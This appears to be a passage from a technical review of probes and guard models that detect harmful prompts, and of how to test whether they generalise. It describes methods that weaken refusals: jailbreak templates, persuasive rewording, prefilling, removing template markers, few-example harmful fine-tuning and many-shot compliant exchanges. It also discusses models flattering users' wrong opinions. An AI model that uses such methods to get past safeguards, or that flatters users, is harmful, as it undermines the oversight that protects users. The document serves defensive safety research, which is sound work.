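A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand, computed from that token and the ones before it. So the last token's hidden state can contain information about the whole prompt.

To train a probe, researchers run safe and harmful prompts through a model and save a hidden state for each one. They leave the model itself unchanged and fit a simple classifier to the saved numbers and their labels. A linear probe flags a prompt if

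*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b* > 0,

where *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the numbers in the hidden state and the probe learns the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and the constant *b*.

If the probe works on new prompts, the hidden states must contain information that predicts the label, but that information may not be about harmfulness. Suppose all the video game forum's unsafe examples were questions and all its safe ones were statements such as "My frame rate drops in ranked matches". A probe could get a perfect score by detecting questions.

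Probes are especially prone to this because a hidden state contains so many numbers. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it has 4,096, and researchers often train probes on fewer than a thousand prompts. With more numbers than prompts, a linear probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only accuracy on held-out prompts is informative, and if those prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probe can still rely on differences between the datasets.

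### Probes that fail on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each of their probes on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. The probes took the last token's hidden state at the last layer as input. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98%. They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The table shows the percentage of prompts the probes labelled correctly for some of the models. The harmless training prompts always came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

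| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Across all seven models, the probes flagged between 0% and 43.4% of the prompts in the unseen harmful sets. The Gemma probe in the last row flagged about 10% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones. Random guessing would have flagged both at about the same rate, so this probe had learned a cue that was misleading on the new data. The cue may have been whether a prompt was a question or a command, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca's harmless prompts are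 mostly commands, as are the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier that only counts words and short word sequences. On familiar data its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%, so a classifier can score well on that data without understanding the prompts. The probes don't necessarily rely on counting words too, because two classifiers can get similar scores in different ways.

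A more direct experiment changed the prompts' content but kept their form. GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of each prompt with harmless ones, so that a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts. When GPT-4o then paraphrased cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Since both versions were harmless, the probes must have been reacting to something in the wording. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

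The paraphrasing experiment lacks a useful comparison because the researchers didn't paraphrase the original harmful prompts in the same way and check whether the probes still flagged them. If the probes did, they would be using content as well as form. GPT-4o's paraphrases may also resemble the harmless training prompts in style.

Probes on the first or middle layer also missed most of AdvBench, as did probes on models without chat or safety training. On cleaned prompts, a small neural network used as the probe did no better than a linear probe.

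Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, accuracy was between 96.5% and 100% on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models therefore had the information needed to classify prompts on which the probes failed. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness, but the test doesn't establish that, because alarming words alone are enough to tell most of the harmful prompts from the safe ones. The cleaned prompts and XSTest would have been a harder test.

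### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

The token position at which the hidden state is read may also matter. Chat templates add fixed markers before and after the user's text. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025; not the BabelSafe team) compares the hidden state at the last token of the user's text with the one at the last marker after it. Both positions are at or after the end of the request, so both hidden states can carry information about all of it.

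Removing the closing markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench from 96.0% to 58.9% and Qwen2's from 98.0% to 81.3%.

The researchers next calculated the average hidden state for harmful requests that a model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They scored every other request by

score = similarity to the refused harmful average − similarity to the answered harmless average,

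using cosine similarity. A positive score means that the request is closer to the harmful requests that the model refused.

The model refused the harmful requests in one group and answered the harmless requests in the other, so only its mistakes can show whether the score reflects harmfulness or refusal. At the end of the user's text, harmful requests that the model had answered mostly still resembled the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it had refused resembled the answered harmless ones. At the last marker, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. If the forum's chatbot wrongly refused "How do I report players who see through walls?", its hidden state would look harmless at the question mark and look like a refusal a few tokens later.

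Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect behaviour. They computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average hidden state of harmless requests from that of harmful ones at the end of the user's text. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average for answered requests from that for refused ones at the last marker. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse 94% of them at the most effective layer, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

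Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers designed a task in which they should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harmfulness direction can't simply make the model more agreeable, because it causes refusals in ordinary conversation. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, since there is no obvious reason why a feature that only identified the source dataset would change the model's answer about harm.

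Jailbreaks that used a fixed template or added a string of optimised text often weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness score high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the request look harmless even at the end of the user's text. A developer could address the first problem by strengthening the link between recognition and refusal, but would also need to improve recognition to address the second. Qwen3Guard often missed the indirect wording in Karne's experiments, which seems to be an example of the second problem.

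Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard, using only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 on prompts that the answering model had handled wrongly. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each detector labelled correctly.

| Answering model | Detector | Successful persuasion attacks | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
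|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | Latent Guard | 41.6 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 2, 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 0.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Latent Guard | 65.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2, 7B | Latent Guard | 75.0 | 91.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2, 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 17.8 | 50.0 | 59.4 |

Latent Guard did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. But in Llama 3 and Qwen2, it caught only 59.3% and 54.6% of the harmful requests that the model had answered. In many of those cases, the harmfulness score was also wrong, so the model hadn't simply recognised the harm and answered anyway. The evidence that a model recognises harm in requests it answers is much stronger for Llama 2.

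In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. This kind of fine-tuning seems to weaken refusal without removing much of the model's recognition of harm.

### How far the findings conflict

In Zhao and colleagues' study, the harmless requests that models refused came from XSTest, so the results are roughly comparable with Wang and colleagues'. Latent Guard wrongly flagged 0% to 21.5% of these requests, while the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of all safe XSTest prompts. Both groups used Alpaca as a source of harmless prompts, so Latent Guard could also have learned differences between datasets. But it is less able to fit small accidental differences, because it compares average hidden states and averages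 scores over all layers.

The position of the hidden state may explain some of the gap. If the last token in Wang and colleagues' experiments was a template marker, their probes used the hidden state at the position where Zhao and colleagues found that it mostly encodes refusal. Researchers could test this by training both kinds of detector on the same prompts at both positions.

The training data may matter more than the position or the design. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* trained its detector, HERALD, on WildGuardMix, whose prompts are far more varied. At each layer, HERALD finds the direction that best separates the two labels and measures how closely the prompt's last hidden state aligns with it. A small classifier uses seven features of these measurements, such as the alignment at the final layer and the first layer where the alignment is high.

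HERALD's F1 was between 97.4 and 98.6 on HarmBench, where the probes trained on a single pair of datasets caught at most 30.5% of the harmful prompts. The difference in measures is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. On ToxicChat's real prompts, HERALD's F1 was only 62.7 to 74.6. Training on more varied data seems to correct many, but not all, of the failures that Wang and colleagues found.

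Even HERALD's good scores are weak evidence that the models represent harmfulness. A simple classifier that reads the embedding layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, scored between 88.3 and 93.8 on HarmBench. Much of HERALD's score may therefore come from vocabulary. The paper's control experiments also suggest this.

| Version of HERALD | Average F1, three models |
|---|---|
| Learned directions, last token | 86.3 to 89.3 |
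| Random directions, last token | 76.9 to 79.9 |
| Learned directions, first token | 79.3 to 82.4 |

The model processes text from left to right, so the first token's hidden state cannot contain information about the words that follow. A score of about 80 from that token implies that either the opening words of these test prompts strongly predict their labels or something went wrong in the evaluation. Either way, HERALD's last-token score of 86 to 89 is less impressive than it looks.

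*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* also reports that the measurements for harmful prompts rise steadily across layers, and interprets this as the model gradually working out the prompt's intent. But HERALD uses a different direction at each layer, so the rise may only mean that the two labels are easier to separate in later layers. On one model, using only the final layer's value lowered average F1 by just 1.5 points.

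Changing a model and observing the effect on its behaviour gives better evidence of whether it has the concept of harm than probing its hidden states does. A probe may do poorly because it learned the wrong feature from those states, or do well because vocabulary alone was enough to classify the prompts.

### Recognising, refusing, explaining and producing harm

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pruned language models, meaning they set some of the weights to zero. They wanted to know whether a model could lose the ability to produce harmful answers but still recognise harmful requests.

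They first disabled a model's refusals and collected its answers to AdvBench. They then scored every weight *W* by

importance = *W* × (change in loss ÷ change in *W*),

where the loss is −log *p*(answer | prompt) and the fraction stands for the derivative. This estimates how setting the weight to zero would affect the model's ability to produce the answer. A strongly negative score means that the weight helps to produce harmful answers. The researchers removed the weights that helped most, but kept any that were also important for ordinary tasks from Alpaca.

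The pruning removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or some 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The researchers then tested four abilities separately:

| Ability | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Producing harm | Harmful request | Automatic score for how harmful and specific the answer is, from 0 to 1 |
| Refusing | Harmful request | Share of answers with refusal phrases |
| Explaining | Request to analyse why a prompt is harmful | Another model's rating, from 1 to 5 |
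| Recognising | Question asking whether a prompt is harmful | Answers on harmful prompts and harmless counterparts |

The pruned models often refused even to say whether a prompt was harmful. Qwen2.5 refused 91% of the time. To get past these refusals, the researchers supplied the first words of the reply, a technique called prefilling. The next table gives the results with prefilling.

| | Llama 3.1, 8B, before | Llama 3.1, 8B, after | Qwen2.5, 14B, before | Qwen2.5, 14B, after |
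|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful prompts called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless prompts called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful content depends on different weights from recognising and explaining it. The drop in harmful answers supports the part about producing it, and they report that the quality of explanations remained largely intact. Recognition worsened more than their summary suggests. Llama still identified every harmful prompt, but it called almost a third of the harmless ones harmful.

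The harmless prompts were counterparts of the harmful ones, so the limits on pair accuracy from the section on matched pairs apply. Assuming every prompt has one partner, Llama's pair accuracy fell from 97% or 98% to 68%, and Qwen's fell from about 99% to between 78% and 88%. Both models could still recognise harm but had become worse at telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

The researchers also used two methods to remove weights that support refusal. This lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 85% to between 6% and 11%, but it also made both models worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Depending on the method, Llama called 39% or 63% of the harmless prompts harmful, and Qwen recognised only 63% or 18% of the harmful ones. With one of the methods, Qwen also gave fluent but wrong explanations, such as saying that a request to pirate software was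 harmful because the phrase was ambiguous.

These results complicate Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal. If recognizing harm and refusing were entirely independent, removing refusal would leave recognition unchanged. The method that damaged Qwen's recognition most also removed about 2,600 times as many weights, so some of the damage may have been general. The sets of weights the researchers identified for the four abilities hardly overlap, but removing one set can still affect the other abilities. A model's mechanisms for recognition and refusal can be partly separate and still depend on each other.

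### Whether harm types share a mechanism

Orgad and colleagues also selected weights using answers about one kind of harm, removed those weights, and measured the effect on answers about another. To test transfer from malware to privacy violations, for example, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights selected for one harm substantially reduced harmful answers about almost all the others. Removing those selected for malware also affected hate speech, though the two topics have little in common.

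This is evidence of a shared mechanism for producing harmful answers, but not for recognising harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between kinds of risk than refusal directions did. A model could therefore have a fairly general way of refusing but still need to learn to recognise each kind of harm. That would be consistent with LEG recognising copyright requests poorly when trained without them, although LEG is a much smaller model of a different type.

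The shared weights may also have more to do with the subjects a model has learned to refuse than with harm itself. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered most of them, but apologised in 73.0% of its replies. Orgad and colleagues chose this subject because models learn to refuse some related requests, such as those about insider trading.

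Safety training seems to help separate the ability to give harmful answers from other abilities. The researchers tested successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model, with refusals disabled and the same limit on the loss of factual knowledge. Pruning reduced the harmfulness of answers by 38.5% in the version trained on example responses and by 94.1% in the next version, which had also learned from comparisons between better and worse responses. The versions differ in more than safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

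Pruning did not erase the underlying knowledge. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the ability to produce harmful answers. A prompt containing 16 invented exchanges in which a chatbot complies with harmful requests also made the pruned Llama about as harmful as the original, with scores of 0.245 and 0.218.

### Learning from risky text without producing it

Pruning is meant to separate recognition from production after training, whereas Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to do so during training. Developers often remove toxic text from a language model's pretraining data so that the model won't imitate it, but this also leaves the model with fewer examples of what toxic text looks like.

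Their method, SLUNG, keeps the toxic text but changes how the model learns from it. A language model normally learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. SLUNG divides the tokens into high-risk and low-risk ones and uses

loss = −sum over *i* of *g*(*i*),

where *g*(*i*) = log *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens) if token *xᵢ* is low-risk, and *g*(*i*) = *f*(*i*) if it is high-risk. In the masked version, *f*(*i*) is zero, so the model gets no reward for predicting a high-risk token. In the unlikelihood version, *f*(*i*) = log(1 − *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens)), which penalises the model for making the token probable. The penalty is about 2.3 if the model gives a high-risk token a probability of 0.9 and about 0.11 if it gives it 0.1.

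In both versions, the high-risk tokens stay in the model's context when it predicts later text. Suppose a player on the forum posts an insult and a moderator replies, "Please don't attack other players." The model gets no reward for predicting the insult, but it can use the insult to predict the reply. Guard models learn in a similar way, since their loss is computed only on the label that follows a risky prompt.

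The researchers continued training OLMo 1B, a small open model, on about 4 billion tokens, roughly 5% of them from Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. An automatic classifier scored each sentence in those documents for toxicity. To measure how much toxic text the models produced, the researchers had them continue 2,000 openings and scored the continuations for toxicity. To measure recognition, they trained probes on 8,000 online comments and tested them on 2,000 others.

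Both versions of SLUNG improved recognition more than ordinary training on the same toxic documents, and the resulting models produced much less toxic text. Training on only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit didn't improve recognition, so the gain did not come merely from familiarity with the site. Both versions kept their advantage after further training to follow instructions. The masked version benefited more from additional toxic text than the unlikelihood version did.

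Wang, Finlayson and colleagues call this measure "understanding", but it has the weakness that the other Wang team identified. The probe's training and test comments come from the same dataset, so it may rely on insulting vocabulary. The toxic and non-toxic comments also share a source, so at least the probe cannot separate them by dataset. Testing the probe on harmless comments that quote or discuss insults would show more clearly what the model had learned.

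A second experiment measured understanding without a probe. The researchers fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the high-risk tokens. They then asked the model questions that named the authors.

| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| SLUNG, masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
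| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. Models trained with SLUNG almost never wrote the names, but they could still use them to find the right facts. However, they gave about a fifth to a quarter fewer correct answers than the model with ordinary training.

Names are much easier to mark as high-risk than harmful intent, which may depend on the whole request. The toxicity experiment used human posts rather than generated prompts, and it didn't test whether the model became better at refusing. A developer could apply the same loss to generated risky prompts followed by suitable responses, then check whether recognition improved on topics left out of the training data.

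### Training a model to refuse reworded requests

SLUNG aims to improve recognition. Consistency training instead starts from requests that a model already refuses when asked plainly but may answer when someone rewords them. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to treat both forms alike. On the forum, a chatbot might refuse "How do I see through walls?" but answer "I'm writing a story about a player who sees through walls. What exactly does he install?" Consistency training would teach it to refuse the second request too.

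In the output-level version, the current model answers the plain request, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the disguised request. No person has to write the answer, and it always reflects the model's current abilities and rules. Examples from an older model could teach outdated rules or lower the quality of the answers.

The activation-level version compares hidden states instead of answers. Its loss is

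loss = average over layers and positions of |*h*(disguised) − *h*₀(plain)|²,

where *h* is a hidden state in the model during training and *h*₀ is the corresponding one in the original model. The loss is small when the model processes the disguised request much as it originally processed the plain one. The researchers compare only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable.

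The researchers first tested whether hidden states affect behaviour in this way on a simpler problem, sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's wrong opinion. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions along with a suggested wrong answer, which the model avoided 49% of the time. When they replaced its hidden states with those from the same question without the suggestion, that rate rose to 86%. Replacing them at just one layer raised it to 65%.

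Irpan and colleagues then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash with each method. For jailbreaks, they measured the share of harmful requests a model fulfilled and the share of harmless ones it answered. They chose training settings by a combined score, so a model couldn't score well just by refusing everything. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to jailbreaks, and output-level training worked better. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. In the sycophancy experiments, output-level training did not lower scores on a test of general knowledge, and slightly raised them for the two largest Gemma models.

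The activation-level version may do worse on jailbreaks because of the token positions it compares. If someone adds text after a harmful request, the ending shared by the original and altered prompts may consist only of the template's closing markers. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last of these markers mainly represent refusal, so training there may do little to change how the model represents the request itself.

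A model that understands a risky prompt should respond the same way when the wording changes and differently when the intent changes. Consistency training teaches only the first. It also spreads the model's existing mistakes, because a model that answers a harmful request in plain form will learn to answer the disguised version too. Developers would still need examples that teach the model to recognise new kinds of harm. They would also need varied disguises, since Wu and colleagues found that protection against one disguise may not extend to another.

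The forum could test both halves by adding a harmless request with the same disguise, such as "I'm writing a story about a moderator who catches players seeing through walls. What exactly does he look for?" If consistency training made the chatbot refuse this as well, it would have learned to refuse requests framed as stories. If the chatbot answered it and still refused the story about installing the cheat, it would have learned to refuse based on the request's purpose.

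## Measurements that separate understanding from memorisation

Each kind of test described so far rules out only some explanations of a high score. A laboratory can rule out more by combining tests. Before it has any results, it should write down what each explanation predicts.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the results to expect on six kinds of test if one of the six explanations in the first section fully accounted for a guard model's high score. The familiar prompts resemble the training set, and some are copied from it.

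| Reason for the high score | Familiar prompts | Paraphrases | Matched pairs | Withheld topic | Withheld generator | Real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised prompts | High on copies | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Resemblance to a training prompt | High | High if close | Low | Low | High on trained topics | Mixed |
| Alarming words | High | High if the words remain | Low | High if topics share the words | High | Mixed |
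| The generator's style | High | High if the same generator rewrites them | Low if one generator wrote both prompts | High | Low | Low |
| Recognition of harm on trained topics only | High | High | High on trained topics | Low | High | High on trained topics |
| Recognition of harmful intent | High | High | High | High | High | High |

All six explanations predict a good score on familiar prompts, so that score can't distinguish between them. Each of the other tests rules out some explanations, but none separates all six. A guard that relies on memory, resemblance, words or style fails on matched pairs, but one that recognises harm only on topics it knows can pass. The latter kind of guard fails when tested on a topic withheld from training, but a guard that relies on alarming words can still pass if prompts on the new topic contain the same words.

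Only a guard that recognises harmful intent should do well on matched pairs that new writers produce on a withheld topic. A low score would fit any of the other five explanations, so the laboratory still needs the separate tests to find out what went wrong. For example, if the video game forum's guard does badly on matched pairs but well on prompts from a new generator, it probably relies on alarming words or on resemblance to training prompts. Testing it on a withheld topic that shares the alarming words would distinguish the two, since only a guard that relies on those words should do well.

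Real guards mix these habits, so most scores will be intermediate. The laboratory has to look at how much each score drops.

### Preparing the comparison

The laboratory first scores the starting model on every test, because some of the final score may not come from training. StepGuard, the guard for AI agents from Zheng and colleagues, correctly labels 88.6% of the records in the ASSE Security test, but its starting model, Qwen3-4B, already labelled 84.6% correctly. On R-Judge, StepGuard scores 89.2% and the starting model 70.0%, so training added much more there.

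The second baseline is a classifier that only counts words. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which treats each word or short sequence of words as separate evidence for a label, and ignored any that appeared in only one training prompt. A laboratory should run such a classifier on the held-out tests as well as on familiar data, because it can also reveal flaws in the tests. If the two prompts in a matched pair share nearly all their words, the classifier should get few pairs right. If it gets 60% right, the pairs contain some clue to the label, perhaps a phrase that the generator adds whenever it writes a safe version.

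The laboratory next uses familiar prompts to choose the cut-off above which the guard flags a prompt, and keeps that cut-off for every later test. The starting model may need a different cut-off from the trained one, but the laboratory should choose both by the same rule, such as flagging 1% of ordinary prompts.

The laboratory should also decide in advance how small a loss counts as no loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that fixes such limits beforehand. If the limit is three points, the whole margin of error around the measured loss must lie within three points of zero. Without a limit, a laboratory could run a small test, find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that the guard had lost nothing.

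The same method includes a null test, which compares two samples from one model to see how large a difference chance can produce. For a guard, the laboratory could train the same model twice on the same prompts, shuffled differently each time. If the two versions score three points apart on the withheld topic, a three-point difference between models trained on different prompt sets is little evidence that one set is better.

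### Withholding topic, tactic and generator together

Most experiments in this field withhold one feature at a time, so a guard can still rely on other familiar ones. It may flag a request on a new topic because the disguise is familiar, or flag a request in a new disguise because the topic is familiar. The first possibility is realistic, since Choi and colleagues found that some guards flagged disguised prompts more often than plain ones.

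To test for this, the laboratory removes every training prompt that has a chosen topic, tactic or generator. It then tests the guard on all eight combinations of seen and withheld features. The forum might withhold match fixing, requests framed as stories, and everything one language model wrote. The table gives invented accuracies for two guards on five of the eight combinations.

| What is new in the test prompts | First guard | Second guard |
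|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 92% |
| Topic | 88% | 88% |
| Tactic | 87% | 87% |
| Generator | 89% | 89% |
| Topic, tactic and generator | 80% | 58% |

The guards look identical when only one feature is new. When all three are new, the first guard loses 12 points, the sum of its separate losses (4, 5 and 3), while the second loses 34. The second must therefore have been relying on whichever features were still familiar. Testing the three combinations with two new features would help to show which features it needed most.

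The laboratory should remove an equal number of random prompts from the comparison guard's training data, as in the single-topic experiments. It also needs to repeat the experiment with several topics, because Islam and Surdeanu found a large loss on copyright but almost none on their other three topics.

Category labels indicate only roughly what a guard was trained on, so the laboratory should also group the test prompts by their similarity to the nearest training prompt and score each group. If a guard's accuracy fell from 95% on the most similar prompts to 60% on the least similar, its accuracy might depend on resemblance to the training prompts. But the less similar prompts may also be harder, so the laboratory should check whether the starting model's accuracy falls in the same way.

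### Writing new prompts of equal difficulty

Young's new prompts were more indirect than the public ones and nearly all of them were harmful, so his results could not separate memorisation from difficulty. In a better design, the same people write both sets under the same instructions. Each public prompt gets a new counterpart with the same kind of harm, a similar length and the same degree of directness. Safe prompts get safe counterparts, so both sets have the same share of unsafe prompts.

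Writers may still make the new prompts harder without meaning to. An older guard, released before the public test, can be used to check for this because it can't have trained on that test. Suppose the older guard labels 74% of the public prompts and 70% of the new ones correctly, while the guard being tested scores 91% and 80%. About 4 points of the tested guard's 11-point fall are probably due to difficulty. The other 7 need another explanation, such as leaked prompts or training on similar ones.

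The new set also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. Young gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for his 145 new prompts. Reducing it to 3 points would take nearly 1,100 prompts, even if they were all independent.

The training set determines which public prompts are familiar to a guard. WildGuardMix includes safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and follow the patterns of XSTest. The medium-sized version of Islam and Surdeanu's guard wrongly flagged 5.6% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on WildGuardMix, compared with 40.0% after training on AEGIS 2.0. Something other than familiarity could also explain the lower rate, because the guard wrongly flagged only 6.8% after training on ToxicChat, which has no such look-alikes. ToxicChat contains few unsafe prompts, so training on it may have taught the guard to flag less. New prompts in a style that none of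 the three datasets imitates would make the comparison fairer.

Zheng and colleagues' method of generating agent records is a useful model for making matched pairs. They first generate a record in which an agent takes an unsafe action. They then keep everything before that action and regenerate the rest in two safe versions, one in which the agent declines and one in which it finds a safe alternative. They also generate a harmless record that uses the same tools. A guard therefore can't tell safe records from unsafe ones by the context or the tools. However, they always generate the unsafe version first, as in BabelSafe, so a laboratory should start from the safe version half of the time.

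Several annotators should then label all the prompts under one policy, without knowing who or what wrote them. Prompts they disagree on should go in a separate group. The annotators' pair accuracy roughly shows how well a careful reader can do.

The test report should give separate results for safe and unsafe prompts. In Zheng and colleagues' results, Qwen3Guard has an accuracy of about 71% on one set of agent actions but an F1 of zero. It caught virtually none of the unsafe actions, and its accuracy was that high only because most of the actions were safe.

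### Retained gain

Retained gain measures how much of the improvement from training carries over to prompts unlike those in the training set:

retained gain = (held-out score after training − held-out score before) ÷ (familiar score after training − familiar score before).

A value of 0 means none of the improvement carried over, and a value of 1 means the guard improved equally on both kinds of prompt.

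Two hypothetical guard models start as the same model. Each test consists of matched pairs of one safe and one unsafe prompt, and the score is the percentage of prompts labelled correctly. The held-out pairs cover topics that neither guard saw in training.

| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts correct | 70% | 94% | 86% |
| Held-out prompts correct | 66% | 70% | 80% |
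| Retained gain | | 4 ÷ 24 = 0.17 | 14 ÷ 16 = 0.88 |
| Pair accuracy, familiar | 44% | 89% | 75% |
| Pair accuracy, held-out | 38% | 42% | 65% |

Model A scored 8 points higher than model B on familiar prompts, but on new topics it kept only a sixth of its improvement, while model B kept seven-eighths.

A guard that labels exactly one prompt in a pair correctly has given both prompts the same label. Model A labelled 70% of the held-out prompts correctly but got both prompts right in only 42% of the pairs, so it gave both prompts the same label in 56% of the pairs. The starting model did so equally often. Training therefore taught model A to tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones on familiar topics but hardly at all on new ones. Model B gave both prompts the same label in only 30% of the held-out pairs.

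The evidence of understanding is stronger for model B, because its labels more often change when the intent changes, even on topics it wasn't trained on. That evidence is only partial, since model B still gets about a third of the held-out pairs wrong. A forum that receives the same few kinds of request every day might reasonably prefer model A, at least until players invent a new way to cheat.

### When the ratio misleads

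Retained gain is unreliable if training barely improves the familiar score. Suppose training raises a strong model's score from 90% to 91% on familiar prompts and from 85% to 86% on held-out ones. The retained gain is 1.0, but it would be 0.5 if the final familiar score had been one point higher by chance, and undefined (a division by zero) if it had been one point lower.

A high starting score can also distort the ratio. A guard that rises from 95% to 99% on familiar prompts and from 70% to 82% on held-out ones has a retained gain of 3.0. This overstates how much it learned about new topics relative to familiar ones, because the familiar score had only 5 points left to gain. Comparing the share of errors that training removed reduces this problem. Training removed 80% of this guard's errors on familiar prompts (4 of 5 points) and 40% on held-out ones (12 of 30), a ratio of 0.5. Models A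 and B keep their order under this measure, at 0.15 and 0.77.

If training makes a guard worse on both tests, dividing one negative gain by the other gives a positive ratio. For example, if scores fall by 8 points on familiar prompts and 6 on held-out ones, the retained gain is 0.75, which looks like good transfer. A guard that gains one point on each test has a higher ratio than model B but has learned almost nothing. The four underlying scores should therefore always appear next to the ratio.

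The familiar and held-out prompts may also differ in difficulty. A laboratory can avoid this problem by using the same test prompts for the fraction's numerator and denominator and changing only the training set. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with withheld sources of risk allows this calculation. On records from the six withheld sources, training raised accuracy by 25.3 points without examples from those sources and by 27.2 points with them, a ratio of 0.93. Transfer to the withheld sources was nearly complete, though some of them may closely resemble the two kept in training.

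### What 10,000 generated prompts are worth

Generated tests often look more precise than they are. A generator may write many versions of one base request, called a seed. If a guard misses one version, it will probably miss others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

Medical and educational researchers have long dealt with the same problem, since patients at one clinic or students in one seminar tend to resemble each other. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

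design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1).

Here *m* is the number of prompts per seed. The within-seed correlation *ρ* is 0 if the guard's result on one version of a seed doesn't help predict its result on another, and 1 if the guard gets either every version right or every version wrong. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would provide as much information.

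A set of 10,000 prompts from 500 seeds, with 20 prompts per seed and a within-seed correlation of 0.5, has a design effect of 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 10.5. The effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 10.5, or about 950. If the guard labels 80% of the prompts correctly, the usual formula gives a margin of error of ±0.8 percentage points. Multiplying that by the square root of 10.5 gives the corrected margin of ±2.5 points.

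More versions of the same seeds hardly help. The table keeps the correlation at 0.5.

| Seeds | Prompts per seed | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 952 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 990 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 3,333 |

Adding 40,000 prompts from the same 500 seeds to the original 10,000 raises the effective sample size by only about 38. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of seeds divided by the correlation between prompts from the same seed. With 500 seeds and a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 1,000. Generating the original 10,000 prompts from 2,000 seeds instead would more than triple the effective sample size.

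The true correlation depends on the guard and on how much the versions differ, so the laboratory has to estimate it from its own results. In medicine it is often small. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, measured 112 characteristics of patients and found a median correlation of 0.0185. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, with a correlation of 0.01 and 100 people per group, the correct margin is about 1.4 times the uncorrected one.

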